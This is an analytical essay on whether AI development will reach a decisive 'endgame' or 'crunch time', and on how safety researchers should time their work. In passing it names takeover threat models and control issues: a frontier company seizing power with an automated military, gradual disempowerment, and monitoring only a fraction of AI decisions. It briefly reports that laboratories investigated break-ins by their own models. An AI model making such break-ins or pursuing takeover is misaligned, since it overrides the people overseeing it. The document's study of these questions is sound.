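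Vendrov's standard of success is much lower than that of Convergence Analysis. For him, an intervention counts as a success if it prevents the disaster at hand and gains a few months or years. He thought permanent security might be impossible, and compared the situation to cryptography, where people have found no perfect method of encryption but can combine imperfect ones into systems that are secure most of the time. A treaty that held for eighteen months would be a success in one of his stories, but it would not be an endgame in the governance researchers' sense.

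### The word inside the laboratories

Coxon resigned on 8 September 2026 after three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote that "accepting this race and entering the 'endgame'" was a gamble that nobody should launch from a private company's Slack, an office messaging service. He added that trying to "speedrun alignment" should require extraordinary confidence that there is no better course. "Speedrun" is a video game term for finishing as fast as possible.

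Coxon put "endgame" in quotation marks, as people do when using someone else's expression. According to a Wall Street Journal report carried by To Vima, he said that many of his colleagues in the industry now use phrases like "crunchtime" and "endgame" for the path toward self-improving models. Gonzales writes that Coxon told WIRED that colleagues had described the next year or two as "crunch time for humanity". By his account, laboratory staff use the two terms almost interchangeably, and both refer to a period of time, not a safe end state.

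In Coxon's sentence, companies enter the endgame by accepting the race, so they could decline. Shlegeris wrote as though the endgame would simply arrive. Both ideas fit chess, where a player may deliberately exchange pieces to reach a favourable ending or be forced into a bad one.

Evan Hubinger confirmed part of the account in a public reply. He wrote that Coxon was correct about what people at Anthropic believe, and that the company does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and is not clearly on track to have one. His statement is more credible because an employee has little to gain from saying this about his employer. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, counts at least four earlier occasions since 2023 on which more senior people gave much the same warning.

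But Hubinger did not use the word "endgame" in the posts that news outlets quoted, so his reply is evidence of what his colleagues fear but doesn't show whether they use the word. His estimate covered the next ten years, while Coxon wrote that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, a little over four years away.

One person's account cannot show how common an expression is. Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and colleagues who shared his worries were probably more likely to discuss them with him. Open Magazine's *AI could kill us all* (2026) says nobody can independently verify his claim that executives express more fear in private than in public. His account also does not show whether managers think in terms of an endgame when they set budgets or approve a training run. Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise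 safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried that the pressure to race would eventually make it do so.

Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, a syndicated profile, describes people who see Coxon's resignation as part of a coordinated plot to win regulation that favours the largest companies. Coxon says he decided to leave on his own and then sought advice from friends and people in AI safety. He gave up his Anthropic shares by leaving two months before they would have vested, although he still holds shares in OpenAI. None of this gives him much reason to invent two office slang terms, and he says he only repeated in public what researchers already discuss privately.

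Laboratory leaders have described the same period in different terms. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters "Welcome to the AGI era" when the company launched its GPT-6 Astra model in September (Financial Express, 2026). Days before Coxon resigned, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for "extreme caution" and wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer.

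Under Shlegeris's criterion, these statements matter more than whether anyone says "endgame". They suggest that by autumn 2026 senior people at OpenAI and Anthropic thought their companies were close to building systems that were both transformative and dangerous. That would put the endgame slightly ahead of the 2027 start Shlegeris had planned for. The evidence is not conclusive, because Hubinger was worried about future models rather than present ones, and Brockman was launching a product, which gave him a commercial reason to announce a new era.

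One of Vendrov's stories is relevant to Coxon's charge that Anthropic races because it trusts nobody else to act responsibly. In the story, a more careful company overtakes Magma, but this alone would not avert the catastrophe, because Magma would still deploy its unsafe system at about the same time. The careful company would have to use its lead to stop Magma or protect the world from it. A laboratory that races because it distrusts the others therefore still needs a plan for using its lead.

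### Endgame, crunch time and the acute risk period

Writers on AI safety also speak of an "acute risk period", the time during which the chance of an AI catastrophe is unusually high. It depends only on the level of danger, whether or not anyone has important choices left or knows what is happening. The period ends when the risk falls to a low level and stays there. An endgame in the governance researchers' sense begins at that point, while Shlegeris's endgame comes before it. "Reaching the endgame" could therefore mean entering the most dangerous years or reaching the safety that follows them.

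An endgame can be long and unhurried. Suppose that in 2030 only three AI companies remain, and their systems negotiate contracts and direct research. Suppose also that governments have agreed to spread the remaining decisions evenly over twenty years. William_S would probably call this the endgame, since there are few players left and some of them are AI systems. It would not be crunch time, because any 18 months would contain only 7.5% of the important decisions. If the chance of catastrophe stayed at 1% a year, all twenty years would be part of the acute risk period.

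A crunch can also end in a pause. Suppose a frightening incident leads the United States and China to negotiate for three months and then halt all large training runs. Those months are crunch time, because many important decisions fall close together and people can still influence them. Whether the halt leads to an endgame depends on how long it lasts. If it holds for centuries, it is the moratorium that Convergence Analysis describes. If training resumes after two years, the companies return to roughly where they were, perhaps with better safeguards and new competitors. Chess has no equivalent to this return, since captured pieces never come back. The negotiators would not know which kind of halt they had agreed to, and either kind would have taken them the same effort.

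People might also recognise an endgame only afterwards. Suppose a company releases what it thinks is a routine upgrade, and investigators later find that the model had passed on to its successors a flaw that nobody could remove. The acute risk period would have begun even if nobody noticed. By Shlegeris's criterion there would have been no endgame, because the company did not believe it was building anything transformative. There would have been hardly any crunch time either, since people are unlikely to influence a decision if they don't know it matters. One participant in a forum discussion warned that the greater strategic clarity people expect near the end may never come, especially if new capabilities keep appearing unpredictably as models grow. Someone who plans to change course when the endgame begins would then need a different trigger, such as a date or a test result chosen in advance.

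## Whether there will be one decisive period

It makes sense to choose a trigger in advance only if there will be a decisive period to detect. The argument that such a period is coming, and that people should act differently because of it, has four premises:

1. AI capability will change greatly within a short interval.
2. Decisions made in that interval will shape the outcome more than those made before or after it.
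3. People outside the few organisations that make those decisions can influence them.
4. People will recognise the interval in time to act.

For short, these are the premises about speed, concentration, influence and recognition.

The word "crunch" can guide action only if all four claims are true. If AI cured most cancers and halved the cost of housing within two years, but legislators could revise every rule they made along the way, change would be very fast but mistakes could still be corrected. If the choices were permanent but five people made them in a closed meeting, no one else could affect the result. If outsiders could have changed those five people's minds but learned of the meeting a year later, it would be too late for them to act.

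The premise about speed needs a little more defence, because decisions can also cluster for other reasons, such as a treaty conference. But a conference is scheduled in advance, and people can prepare for it without a theory of AI. If AI changed slowly, there would be little reason to expect a crunch with no set date, and people could usually learn from their mistakes as they went.

An argument that depends on four premises is also less likely to hold than any one of them. Someone who gives each premise a 70% chance, assuming that the earlier ones hold, should give all four together a chance of 0.7⁴, or about 24%. A chance of that size may still justify modest precautions.

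### A century in a decade

The most detailed case for fast change is *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by the philosopher Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse. They argue that once AI can do almost all the thinking involved in research, a century's worth of technological progress will probably take less than ten years. Those ten years would begin soon after AI research effort matches that of humans, possibly with a lag of a few years.

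To show what a century of technological progress in a decade would be like, "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" compresses the events of 1925 to 2025 into ten years. In this timeline, people walk on the moon in mid-1929, and about 200 days separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first test of an atomic bomb. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that the administration would have chosen a far riskier course if it had had only 24 hours to decide.

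MacAskill and Moorhouse expect technology to speed up while people and their institutions mostly do not. If people's thinking sped up by the same factor, the same history would just happen faster. To illustrate the mismatch, they suggest imagining the same century of inventions with everyone awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

They base their forecast on a comparison of growth rates. The number of human researchers grows by about 4% a year. If the trends they describe lasted until AI matched human researchers, more efficient models and more computer chips would let AI research effort grow at least 25-fold a year.

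They then ask how much research effort a century in a decade would take, using a standard formula from growth economics:

growth rate of technology = α × S^λ × A^−β

Here S is research effort, A is the level of technology and α is a constant. The exponent λ is 0.75 because researchers working at the same time partly duplicate one another's work, and β is 2.4 because ideas get harder to find as technology advances. To make technology grow ten times as fast, research effort must first jump by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5. It must then grow by 40% a year, ten times the usual 4%, to keep up as ideas get harder to find. Over ten years, that growth multiplies research effort by another 29, so the total increase is a factor of 21.5 × 29, or a little over 600.

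Their conservative scenario easily exceeds this. In this scenario, the largest training runs stop growing and AI does not accelerate its own improvement, but AI research effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade.

One objection is that research involves more than thinking. Drug trials take time, and laboratories need equipment. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that a century of progress could come mainly from fields such as mathematics and computational biology, where experiments matter less, and that AI could plan each experiment far more carefully than people can now. They allow for physical bottlenecks by raising the requirement to 10,000-fold, still far below ten million.

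However, one of their footnotes shows how much the result depends on the formula. If researchers soon ran out of tasks they could do in parallel, technology would grow only with the logarithm of research effort. Ten million times as much effort would then produce growth of about 20% a year, against a target of roughly 15%, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. The authors concede that their case is no longer clear under this assumption. The forecast therefore depends less on the growth of AI research effort than on how far thinking can replace experiments.

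A fast decade might also pass without a crunch of a few months, with important decisions arriving at ten times the usual rate throughout. A shorter burst is more likely if AI systems improve their own software in an accelerating loop. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider such a loop roughly as likely as not.

### Whether adoption sets the pace

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, disagree with this view in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to electricity and expect its effects to be profound but slow. Narayanan's slides on the essay divide the process into four stages: researchers develop a method, companies build products with it, early users try them, and organisations and laws adapt. Each stage has its own speed limit, so the transformation takes decades.

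*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a follow-up from September 2025, forecasts slow effects even if AI capabilities keep advancing rapidly. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users were using them on any given day. The share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. The follow-up also cites air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology even though everyone can see the drawbacks of keeping it.

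These figures are old for such a fast-moving field, but the distinction they illustrate is sound. A company can release a new model to hundreds of millions of people in a day, but those people take much longer to reorganise their work around it. Narayanan and Kapoor can therefore accept that AI capability might change greatly in a short time and still deny that the world would change as quickly.

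The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, replied to them in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The reply disputes six of the essay's theses, beginning with slow adoption and the existence of strict speed limits.

The limits on adoption are weakest inside the companies that build AI. A company that wants to use a new model for its own research needs only its own staff, who built the model, to adopt it. It does not have to wait for hospitals, farmers or a change in the law. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. More code does not necessarily mean more progress, but the increase suggests that adoption at Anthropic has not been slow.

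Narayanan and Kapoor think that recursive self-improvement would not lead to superintelligence, because the bottlenecks to building and deploying powerful AI lie mostly outside the systems themselves and an AI cannot remove them by improving its own design. They add in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if anyone achieves recursive self-improvement. In 2025 they thought the field was nowhere close to this. Anthropic now writes that recursive self-improvement is not inevitable but could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for, although the company relies partly on previously unpublished internal data.

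Slow adoption protects people only from changes that need their cooperation. A hospital can decline to buy a diagnostic system, but that won't stop someone from attacking it with a new bioweapon. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a company at the technological frontier building an automated military force from scratch and using it to seize power. Such a company would need factories and time, but not customers. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critic writing as oliviahelens accepts much of what Narayanan and Kapoor say about slow adoption and unreliable systems but rejects their view of AI as merely a tool. Her position is consistent, because a technology could take decades to change most workplaces and still give a few people, or a few AI systems, dangerous powers much earlier.

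### Choices that are hard to reverse

Compressing a century into a decade brings decisions closer together but does not make any of them more important. MacAskill and Moorhouse base their case for the decisions' importance on what they call grand challenges. A grand challenge is a development whose handling changes the expected value of the future by at least one part in a thousand, on a scale from immediate human extinction to the best civilisation people could build. Examples include AI takeover, new weapons, the legal rights of digital minds, and the ownership of resources in space.

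Many of these choices would be hard to undo. Today even a dictator depends on soldiers and officials who may desert him. If an army of machines obeyed only the ruler, this check would disappear, and the ruler could replace any machine with a copy of one known to obey. Governments might also use AI to enforce treaties that neither side could leave, even if both later regretted them.

Early leads could also become permanent. In ordinary exponential growth, a country one year ahead of its rival on the same path stays ahead by the same ratio. MacAskill and Moorhouse give an example in which growth accelerates, so that an economy's size after t periods is e^(t²). The economy of a country one period ahead is e^((t+1)²), which is larger by a factor of e^(2t+1). The leader's economy is about 20 times as large as its rival's after one period and about 150 times after two. A choice that affects who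 gets ahead would then matter much more than the same choice in an ordinary decade.

This is a good argument that decisions made during the interval will matter more than those made after it, but a weaker argument that they will matter more than those made before it. Some of the authors' own examples suggest that earlier decisions could matter more. For instance, they suggest that the United States and China could agree now that whichever of them builds superintelligence first will share the benefits. Each might prefer a guaranteed 20% of the power and wealth to a 20% chance of having all of it. Once one country has won, it has no reason to sign. The most important decision about sharing power might therefore be one that governments make, or fail to make, before the interval begins, when little seems to be happening.

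### Influence that drains away

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a catastrophe with no decisive moment. It argues that economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human workers. Labour receives about 60% of American national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. A government that needs its citizens to work and pay taxes has a reason to keep them healthy and reasonably content.

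AI could remove that reason one step at a time. A company replaces some of its staff because a competitor has done so. Wages fall as a share of income, so workers have less to spend and businesses respond less to what they want. The government comes to depend on taxes from AI companies and has less need to listen to voters. The companies use their profits to influence politicians and public opinion, which makes the next round of replacement easier. No AI system seizes power at any point, and no single decision looks like a disaster to the person who makes it. People might even get richer for a while as their share of economic power shrinks.

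A gradual loss of influence fits the idea of a crunch badly, as an invented example shows. If human influence over the economy and the state falls by 5% of its remaining level every year, about 8% of it is left after 50 years. The first 18 months bring the largest loss of any 18-month period, but they account for only about 8% of the total loss over the 50 years. Someone who waited for a decisive period would never see one, and she would have less influence with each year she waited. The best time to act would therefore be now, although next year would be almost as good.

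One reply is that a slow decline can still end suddenly. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as a series of smaller disruptions that weaken society until a critical event triggers a catastrophe. Even then, the important decisions might come earlier, while society is still being weakened, because preventing one trigger would do little good if the next one would have the same effect.

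*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that gradual scenarios assume AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. People might not tolerate that loss. Mass unemployment could bring down a government or lead to a ban on automation in some industries, and the months in which politicians drafted the ban would look much like crunch time. Kulveit and colleagues, however, give a reason to doubt that people would organise in time, since the companies that gain from automation would spend some of those gains persuading everyone to accept it.

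The disagreement between the two papers is also smaller than it looks. "Gradual" means without a jump in capability or an open seizure of power, and it does not specify how many years the process takes. If technology advanced ten times as fast, a loss of influence that would have taken fifty years might take far fewer, although the slow adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor describe would lengthen it again. MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss *Gradual Disempowerment* and include the erosion of human control among their grand challenges. A decade could contain both a few dramatic choices and thousands of small decisions that give up human control. This is a problem for anyone who talks of crunch time, because getting through the dramatic choices would not stop the gradual loss of control.

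### What an outsider can still affect

Narayanan and Kapoor think AI does good or harm when people deploy it rather than when a company develops it, and that this gives regulators, employers and users many opportunities to intervene. For example, a hospital can insist on tests, and a court can hold a manufacturer liable.

Most of these opportunities disappear if the decisive steps happen inside a laboratory. If a company uses its best model only to design the next one, there are no customers who could refuse the model, and there may be no product for a regulator to examine. Outsiders learn what the company chooses to publish or what its employees reveal.

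They can still affect some of what the laboratory needs. It must buy chips and electricity, and governments can restrict both. It needs investors, who can be frightened off. Its staff can resign, as Coxon did, while it still needs them. The law can also constrain the laboratory, provided somebody can detect violations.

Much of this influence has to be in place beforehand. An official who already has a legal right to inspect training runs can use it within days, but one who first needs a new law may not get it before the interval is over. Emergencies do not always make governments act faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that in 2020 American regulators held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because they had to publish notice of such meetings at least 15 days ahead. If regulators found it hard to save a month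 during a pandemic, a legislature is unlikely to design a new inspection regime within six months.

Elections have the same problem. An 18-month period that began just after an American president took office would end before voters could choose another one. Voters would have influenced the outcome at the previous election, when few of them may have been thinking about AI. The premise about influence is therefore more plausible for people who already hold a relevant position, and for work done early enough to put someone else in one. It is least plausible for people who start looking for ways to help only after hearing that crunch time has begun.

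### Recognising the period in time

Hadshar compared a probability that jumps from 5% to 65% with one that stays near 48% indefinitely. Such a jump is likely to be rare. A probability of 5% means odds of 1 to 19, and 65% means odds of 13 to 7, so the jump requires evidence that is about 35 times as likely if the period has begun as if it has not.

A single event might provide that much evidence, for example if independent inspectors confirmed that a laboratory's AI systems had run its research for six months with no human researchers. Ordinary news is much weaker evidence. If a surprisingly good test result is 1.5 times as likely when the period has begun as when it hasn't, it would take about nine independent results like this to change the probability as much. In practice, some evidence would point the other way, such as a disappointing product or a survey showing slow adoption, and the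 probability might move up and down around the middle of the range for years.

An individual who puts the probability that the period has begun at 48% can still act sensibly. At that probability, a precaution is worth taking if its benefit when the period has begun is at least 1.1 times the loss when it has not. At 5%, the benefit would have to be 19 times the loss. Estimates near 50% are a larger problem for groups. Four colleagues might agree that each will switch to emergency work once they put the probability above 50%. If their estimates start between 2% and 8% and a dramatic finding raises them to between 55% and 75%, all four switch in the same week. If their estimates are 43%, 47%, 51% and 54%, only two switch, and each month's news may move someone above or below 50%.

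Both critiques give reasons to expect the muddle. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people may not know whether anyone has built AGI even after the fact, partly because the concept is so imprecise. They plan to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project for testing AI agents, into an early warning system that shows when agents cross thresholds of practical importance. They regard crossing these thresholds as necessary but not always sufficient for large effects. Kulveit and colleagues warn that rapid growth and apparent prosperity could hide a loss of human influence from anyone watching the usual economic statistics.

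### The hinge of history

Philosophers have discussed a similar claim about a much longer period. Derek Parfit wrote in *On What Matters* (2011) that we live during the hinge of history, and that if people acted wisely over the next few centuries, humanity would survive its most dangerous and decisive period. A decisive period that lasts for centuries does not by itself give anyone a reason to change their plans for this year.

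MacAskill questioned the idea in *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?*, a paper he wrote some years before his work with Moorhouse. He asked whether the present is the time when people can do the most good by spending resources directly instead of saving them for their successors. He doubted that it is the most influential time, but allowed that it may be unusually influential.

One of his objections is that any particular time is unlikely to be the most influential. If civilisation lasts a million years, it has 10,000 centuries, so before looking at any evidence, the chance that ours is the most influential is 1 in 10,000. Raising that chance to about even odds would require evidence 10,000 times as likely if ours is the most influential century as if it is not. A common reply is that early centuries are not typical, because a catastrophe in one of them would eliminate all the later ones.

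This objection is much weaker when applied to AI. If a decisive period of 18 months will happen in the next hundred years, and every date is equally likely, the chance that it is the next 18 months is 1.5%. Evidence that is about 65 times as likely if the period is starting now than if it is not would raise that to even odds. That is demanding, but far less so than a factor of 10,000. The calculation also assumes that there will be exactly one such period, which the argument has to establish.

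MacAskill's other main objection is that people in the past who wanted to help the distant future usually did not know enough to do it well. Someone with that aim in 1900 would not have thought of nuclear weapons or AI, and might have done more good by leaving money to people who would know more. Tyre was responding to a similar argument on a scale of years, that alignment work goes better once researchers can experiment on systems like the ones they need to align. Both arguments favour waiting, but only until the important choices become permanent. Someone who expects that to happen in 2030 can spend a few years learning, but then has to act on what she knows.

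MacAskill's position in the hinge debate is consistent with his and Moorhouse's claim that AI will probably bring an unusual number of consequential choices within a decade or so. That claim does not require the decade to be the most important there will ever be, and neither does anyone else's talk of crunch time.

### Where the two sides disagree

*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint article published in Asterisk in November 2025, sets out where the two sides agree. Both expect AI to keep improving without a sudden break. The *AI 2027* group thinks progress will accelerate rapidly around the time that AI automates AI research, and that the world could be radically different within a decade. Narayanan and Kapoor, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, expect gradual improvement from year to year, as with earlier technologies.

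Their main dispute is therefore about speed, particularly whether research inside a few companies can escape the limits that slow AI down everywhere else. Much of the disagreement about whether there will be one decisive period follows from this, because if effects take decades, people will have time to correct most mistakes and few decisions will be final. Kulveit and colleagues raise a separate dispute about such a period, because in their scenario the loss becomes permanent without anyone making a decisive choice.

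Neither side has argued as much about whether outsiders could influence the outcome or would recognize a decisive period in time, although a person deciding what to do needs answers to both questions. Narayanan and Kapoor, who do not expect a decisive period, are the most confident that outsiders can shape the outcome. Their confidence depends on AI having its effects through products that other people must agree to use. Those who expect the decisive steps to happen in private, within months, cannot be confident for the same reason, and they have to explain how anyone outside the laboratory would find out in time.

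## What to work on before such a period and what to leave for it

A researcher has to choose her next project even if she cannot tell whether a decisive period is coming. In 2021, Tyre took as his premise that most of the useful safety work will happen in the last few years. If so, earlier work is mainly preparation for those years, which seems to give her a rule for choosing.

The rule doesn't follow from that premise alone. Suppose the number of safety researchers doubles every year for five years, starting from one unit of work in the first year. The total is 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 units, and the last two years account for 24 of them, or 77%. Most of the work comes late only because more people are doing it, and an hour of research in the first year could be worth as much as an hour in the fifth. The rule holds only if research becomes more valuable later, or if an hour spent preparing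 now yields more than an hour of research then. Whether either is true depends on the kind of work and how far away the period is.

### Tyre's preparations

Tyre began his list with access. Alignment research is of little use if the company that deploys the critical system never applies it, so he wanted alignment researchers to work at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, in positions where their results could reach the systems in time. Nobody can get into such a position in a week, because it depends on being hired and trusted.

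Tyre also expected the work itself to change. In 2021 most alignment research was theoretical, and he gave two reasons. The first was that some researchers believed correcting visible failures one at a time would only push a capable system towards failures that people could not recognise, so safety required a deep theory, perhaps with proofs. The second was that there were no powerful systems to experiment on. In final crunch time such systems would exist, and researchers could use experimental results to build better theory. Tyre therefore suggested that researchers accustomed to abstract work should practise experimental work beforehand. By late 2026, laboratories were doing experimental work in earnest as they investigated break-ins by their own models.

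He favored acquiring knowledge early so that nobody would have to spend the final years studying a subject they could have learned before. The same applied to research methods. But it is hard to guess which subjects to learn, and someone who prepares for the wrong approach has to start again when there is least time.

Tyre recommended fixing ordinary productivity problems, such as procrastination and poor sleep, in advance. He also proposed spending a week or a month every year getting as much research done as possible, whatever it cost. He thought, for example, that he might work better with a paid assistant always nearby to talk through problems. The expense made no sense in normal life, but it would in final crunch time, and a trial run would show whether the arrangement worked.

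Rest was on the list because ambitious people often work past the point where another hour reduces what they get done. Tyre also described a subtler mistake, taking the least rest that keeps a person functioning instead of the amount that produces the most work. Yudkowsky had once wondered whether to take two days off between research days, because his research seemed better after two days' rest. He would then work one day in three, so he would have to achieve a little more than twice as much on each research day to get more done than in an ordinary five-day week. That is a large increase, but a person can test whether rest produces it, and Tyre wanted people to run such experiments before the answer mattered.

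He expected new AI tools to arrive once a month or faster near the end. People tend to use a new tool only for what their old one could do, so learning tools quickly would be very valuable.

The last item was composure. Tyre imagined being one of a few hundred people on whom the future depended, and feared that some would deceive themselves about the situation and others would become frantic or depressed. He could not name the virtue that would protect them and was unsure how anyone could cultivate it, though he guessed that meditation might help. A reader pointed out that armies need the same quality and may get it by selecting the right people rather than by training everyone. If so, the useful preparation is to decide early who will be in charge.

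Other readers suggested rehearsals. Researchers at AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, had talked about holding a fire drill but never held one. They would have spent a day or a week pretending that DeepMind had just announced a system that could pass for human in conversation, that journalists were asking for interviews, and that there was an emergency meeting that evening. Another reader thought that many groups of two to four people could greatly increase their output if they trusted each other and understood each other's vocabulary, which they would need to work on before crunch time.

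Tyre labelled his post a brainstorm and offered no evidence that these preparations work. Most of the habits take little effort and would benefit anyone with a demanding job. Access and specialist knowledge take years to acquire, so the timing of the period matters much more for them.

### Ord's theory of timing

The philosopher Toby Ord set out a more general theory seven years earlier in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), an essay for the Global Priorities Project. He named one effect that favours late work and four that favour early work.

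Nearsightedness is the effect that favours late work. The further away a threat is, the harder it is to see what form it will take or how best to tackle it. Someone might spend ten years making self-improving AI safe, then learn that she had chosen the wrong part of the problem or that mainstream researchers would have solved it anyway. She could have done more by waiting until the threat was clearer.

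Ord weighed this against the benefit of changing course early. If a field is training specialists for the wrong danger, each year of delay adds people who will need retraining. Self-improvement also brings benefits for longer if it comes sooner, which is why people usually take degrees at the start of a career. Another reason to act early is growth, by which Ord meant using labour now to obtain more labour later. Money invested at a few percent a year might buy twice as much work after two or three decades, and he thought an early hour spent building a movement could well produce a hundred hours of later work.

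His fourth effect, serial depth, applies to tasks whose stages people have to finish in order. Builders cannot start the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth, however many of them there are. Research that builds on earlier research may have the same structure. Ord was least certain about this effect because the business examples he knew called for a head start of a couple of years at most. It is still the main reason to do some direct research early, and Steven Byrnes, among others, thinks some safety work cannot wait for the endgame.

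Ord presented rough guesses about the size of these effects. Specific research in 2014 might easily have less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later, and work on growth or direction might have ten times as much value. If both comparisons are with the same hour of later research, the best use of an early hour is a hundred times as valuable as the worst.

They also depended on a long wait. In the survey Ord relied on, the median expert gave roughly human-level AI an even chance of arriving by 2040. Among the most prominent researchers, the median date was 2050. If a movement grows by 30% a year, one hour of recruitment becomes a hundred after about seventeen and a half years, but only 1.7 after two. An investment that returns 3% a year doubles in 23 years but gains only 6% in two. If the date is close, most of the benefit of early growth disappears, and so does most of the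 nearsightedness.

In 2014, Ord recommended more work on direction, skills and growth "over the next decade", which ended in 2024. His advice still applies almost unchanged for someone who expects transformative AI around 2050, but the same theory implies that someone who expects it in 2028 should do direct work now. The case for preparing first and doing direct work later was therefore much stronger in 2014 or 2021 than it is now for anyone who thinks the period is a year or two away.

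Ord conceded that some early research is necessary even if the date is distant, because it can show whether a risk is credible and give a subject the academic standing that attracts other researchers. One reader of his essay argued that people who only talk about doing research attract others who like to talk about it, rather than the researchers they would attract by doing interesting work. The same reader warned that a movement might disband before its members did the work they had postponed.

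Political advocacy raises a similar problem. People who want to postpone it say that nobody yet knows which policies would help, that the movement has not learned how to advocate well, and that too few senior politicians support it. More research could help identify useful policies, but waiting seems less likely to teach the movement how to lobby or to win over politicians.

Some of the early investment in growth appears to have succeeded. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* describes MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers that admits 4–7% of its applicants. The programme reports that over 80% of its alumni now work full-time in AI safety and security. Because admission is so selective, some of them would presumably have entered the field anyway, so the figure overstates the effect of the training. But several years' worth of alumni are now in place, and nobody could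 have trained them in the autumn of 2026 alone.

### Two programmes and one uncertain date

An invented example shows how the choice depends on the odds. Programme L is worth 10 if it has four years to mature and nothing if the decisive period begins before then. Programme S is worth 4 whenever the period begins. If *p* is the chance that the period begins more than four years from now, L has an expected value of 10*p*, so it is better than S only if *p* is above 40%.

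| Chance that the period is more than four years away | Expected value of L | Value of S | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 | 4 | S |
| 40% | 4 | 4 | Equal |
| 60% | 6 | 4 | L |
| 80% | 8 | 4 | L |

A person who thinks the period will probably begin within four years can still be right to choose L. If *p* is 45%, for example, L will probably be worth nothing, but its expected value is 4.5.

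Some people argue that short timelines should get more weight in planning than their probability alone would give them. Delaney's *What timelines to act on* gives several reasons. If AI arrives soon, fewer people will have had the chance to work on safety, so each of them contributes more. It is also easier to predict how developers will build AI in the next few years than in twenty years, so useful work is easier to find.

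Another reason is that the danger may be concentrated in the short case. Suppose there is a 20% chance that transformative AI arrives within four years, and that the chance of catastrophe is 25% if it does and 5% if it comes later. The short case contributes 0.2 × 25% = 5 percentage points of risk and the long case 0.8 × 5% = 4 points. The short case then accounts for more than half the danger despite being only 20% likely, so someone whose only aim is to prevent a catastrophe should give it more than a fifth of her attention.

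In the example, this means multiplying the value of anything achieved in the short case by a weight *w*. L achieves nothing in that case, so only S gains. L is now better if

10*p* > 4*p* + 4*w*(1 − *p*), which means *p* > 2*w* / (3 + 2*w*)

| Weight on the short case | L is better if *p* is above |
|---|---|
| ½ | 25% |
| 1 | 40% |
| 2 | 57% |
| 3 | 67% |

A weight of 3 makes S the better choice even for someone who thinks there is a 65% chance of having more than four years.

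Whether the weight should be above 1 is disputed. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* points out that some strategies work only if there is enough time. Outreach to high-school and college students seems much less valuable if AI arrives in 2027 than if it arrives in 2035 or 2045. So does helping candidates win state or junior national offices, from which they might later reach more influential posts. If long timelines offer many such opportunities, a person may be able to achieve more in them, even with more colleagues.

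Being one of few workers is an advantage only if they can still accomplish something. Suppose 1,000 people work on safety if AI comes soon and 10,000 if it comes late. A newcomer adds 0.1% to the workforce in the short case and 0.01% in the long one. If the short case leaves so little time that the same percentage increase in effort accomplishes a tenth as much, the advantage is gone. The advantage could also be counted twice, because whoever estimated that S was worth 4 in the short case may already have allowed for the lack of other workers.

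A reader of *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines*, by the AI safety researcher Nikola Jurkovic, argued that if AGI was that close, the outcome was surely already settled, or one person could shift it by at most 0.1%, which the reader called meaningless when the outcome was extinction or survival. Jurkovic replied that a near date possibly makes the problem harder to influence but also leaves it more neglected. He could have added that a shift of 0.1 percentage points matters, because a thousand people who each reduced the chance of extinction by that much, without duplicating one another's work, could in principle eliminate it.

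All of this is easier for a funder than for an individual such as a student, who can pursue only one career at a time. A funder with money for twenty researchers can put some on L and some on S, and the later hires on either programme will probably add less than the earlier ones.

### What people said they would change

In 2023 Shlegeris listed what he thought he should change about his work once his endgame began. He was researching speculative new alignment techniques, which might come too late to be useful. He was also constructing artificial versions of problems he expected later, when he would probably be able to find alarming behaviour in the models themselves. His organisation, Redwood Research, was independent and had little contact with the AI laboratories. In the endgame he expected to work at a laboratory or at least deal with them constantly, and he was unsure whether Redwood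 should continue to exist.

He compared himself to a first-year undergraduate, for whom each month is about 2% of the degree, enough to matter but not enough to require a sprint, so he did not think he should start the endgame early. He planned to put about 70% of his effort into his current research and 20% into learning things with no immediate benefit, with a little left for preparing for his later role. One way to prepare was to become the obvious expert on a problem the laboratories would face. For example, if AI systems made huge numbers of decisions on their own, staff might be able to check only 0.1% of them and would need a good way of choosing which. Someone who had already studied that question for four years would be very useful once it became urgent.

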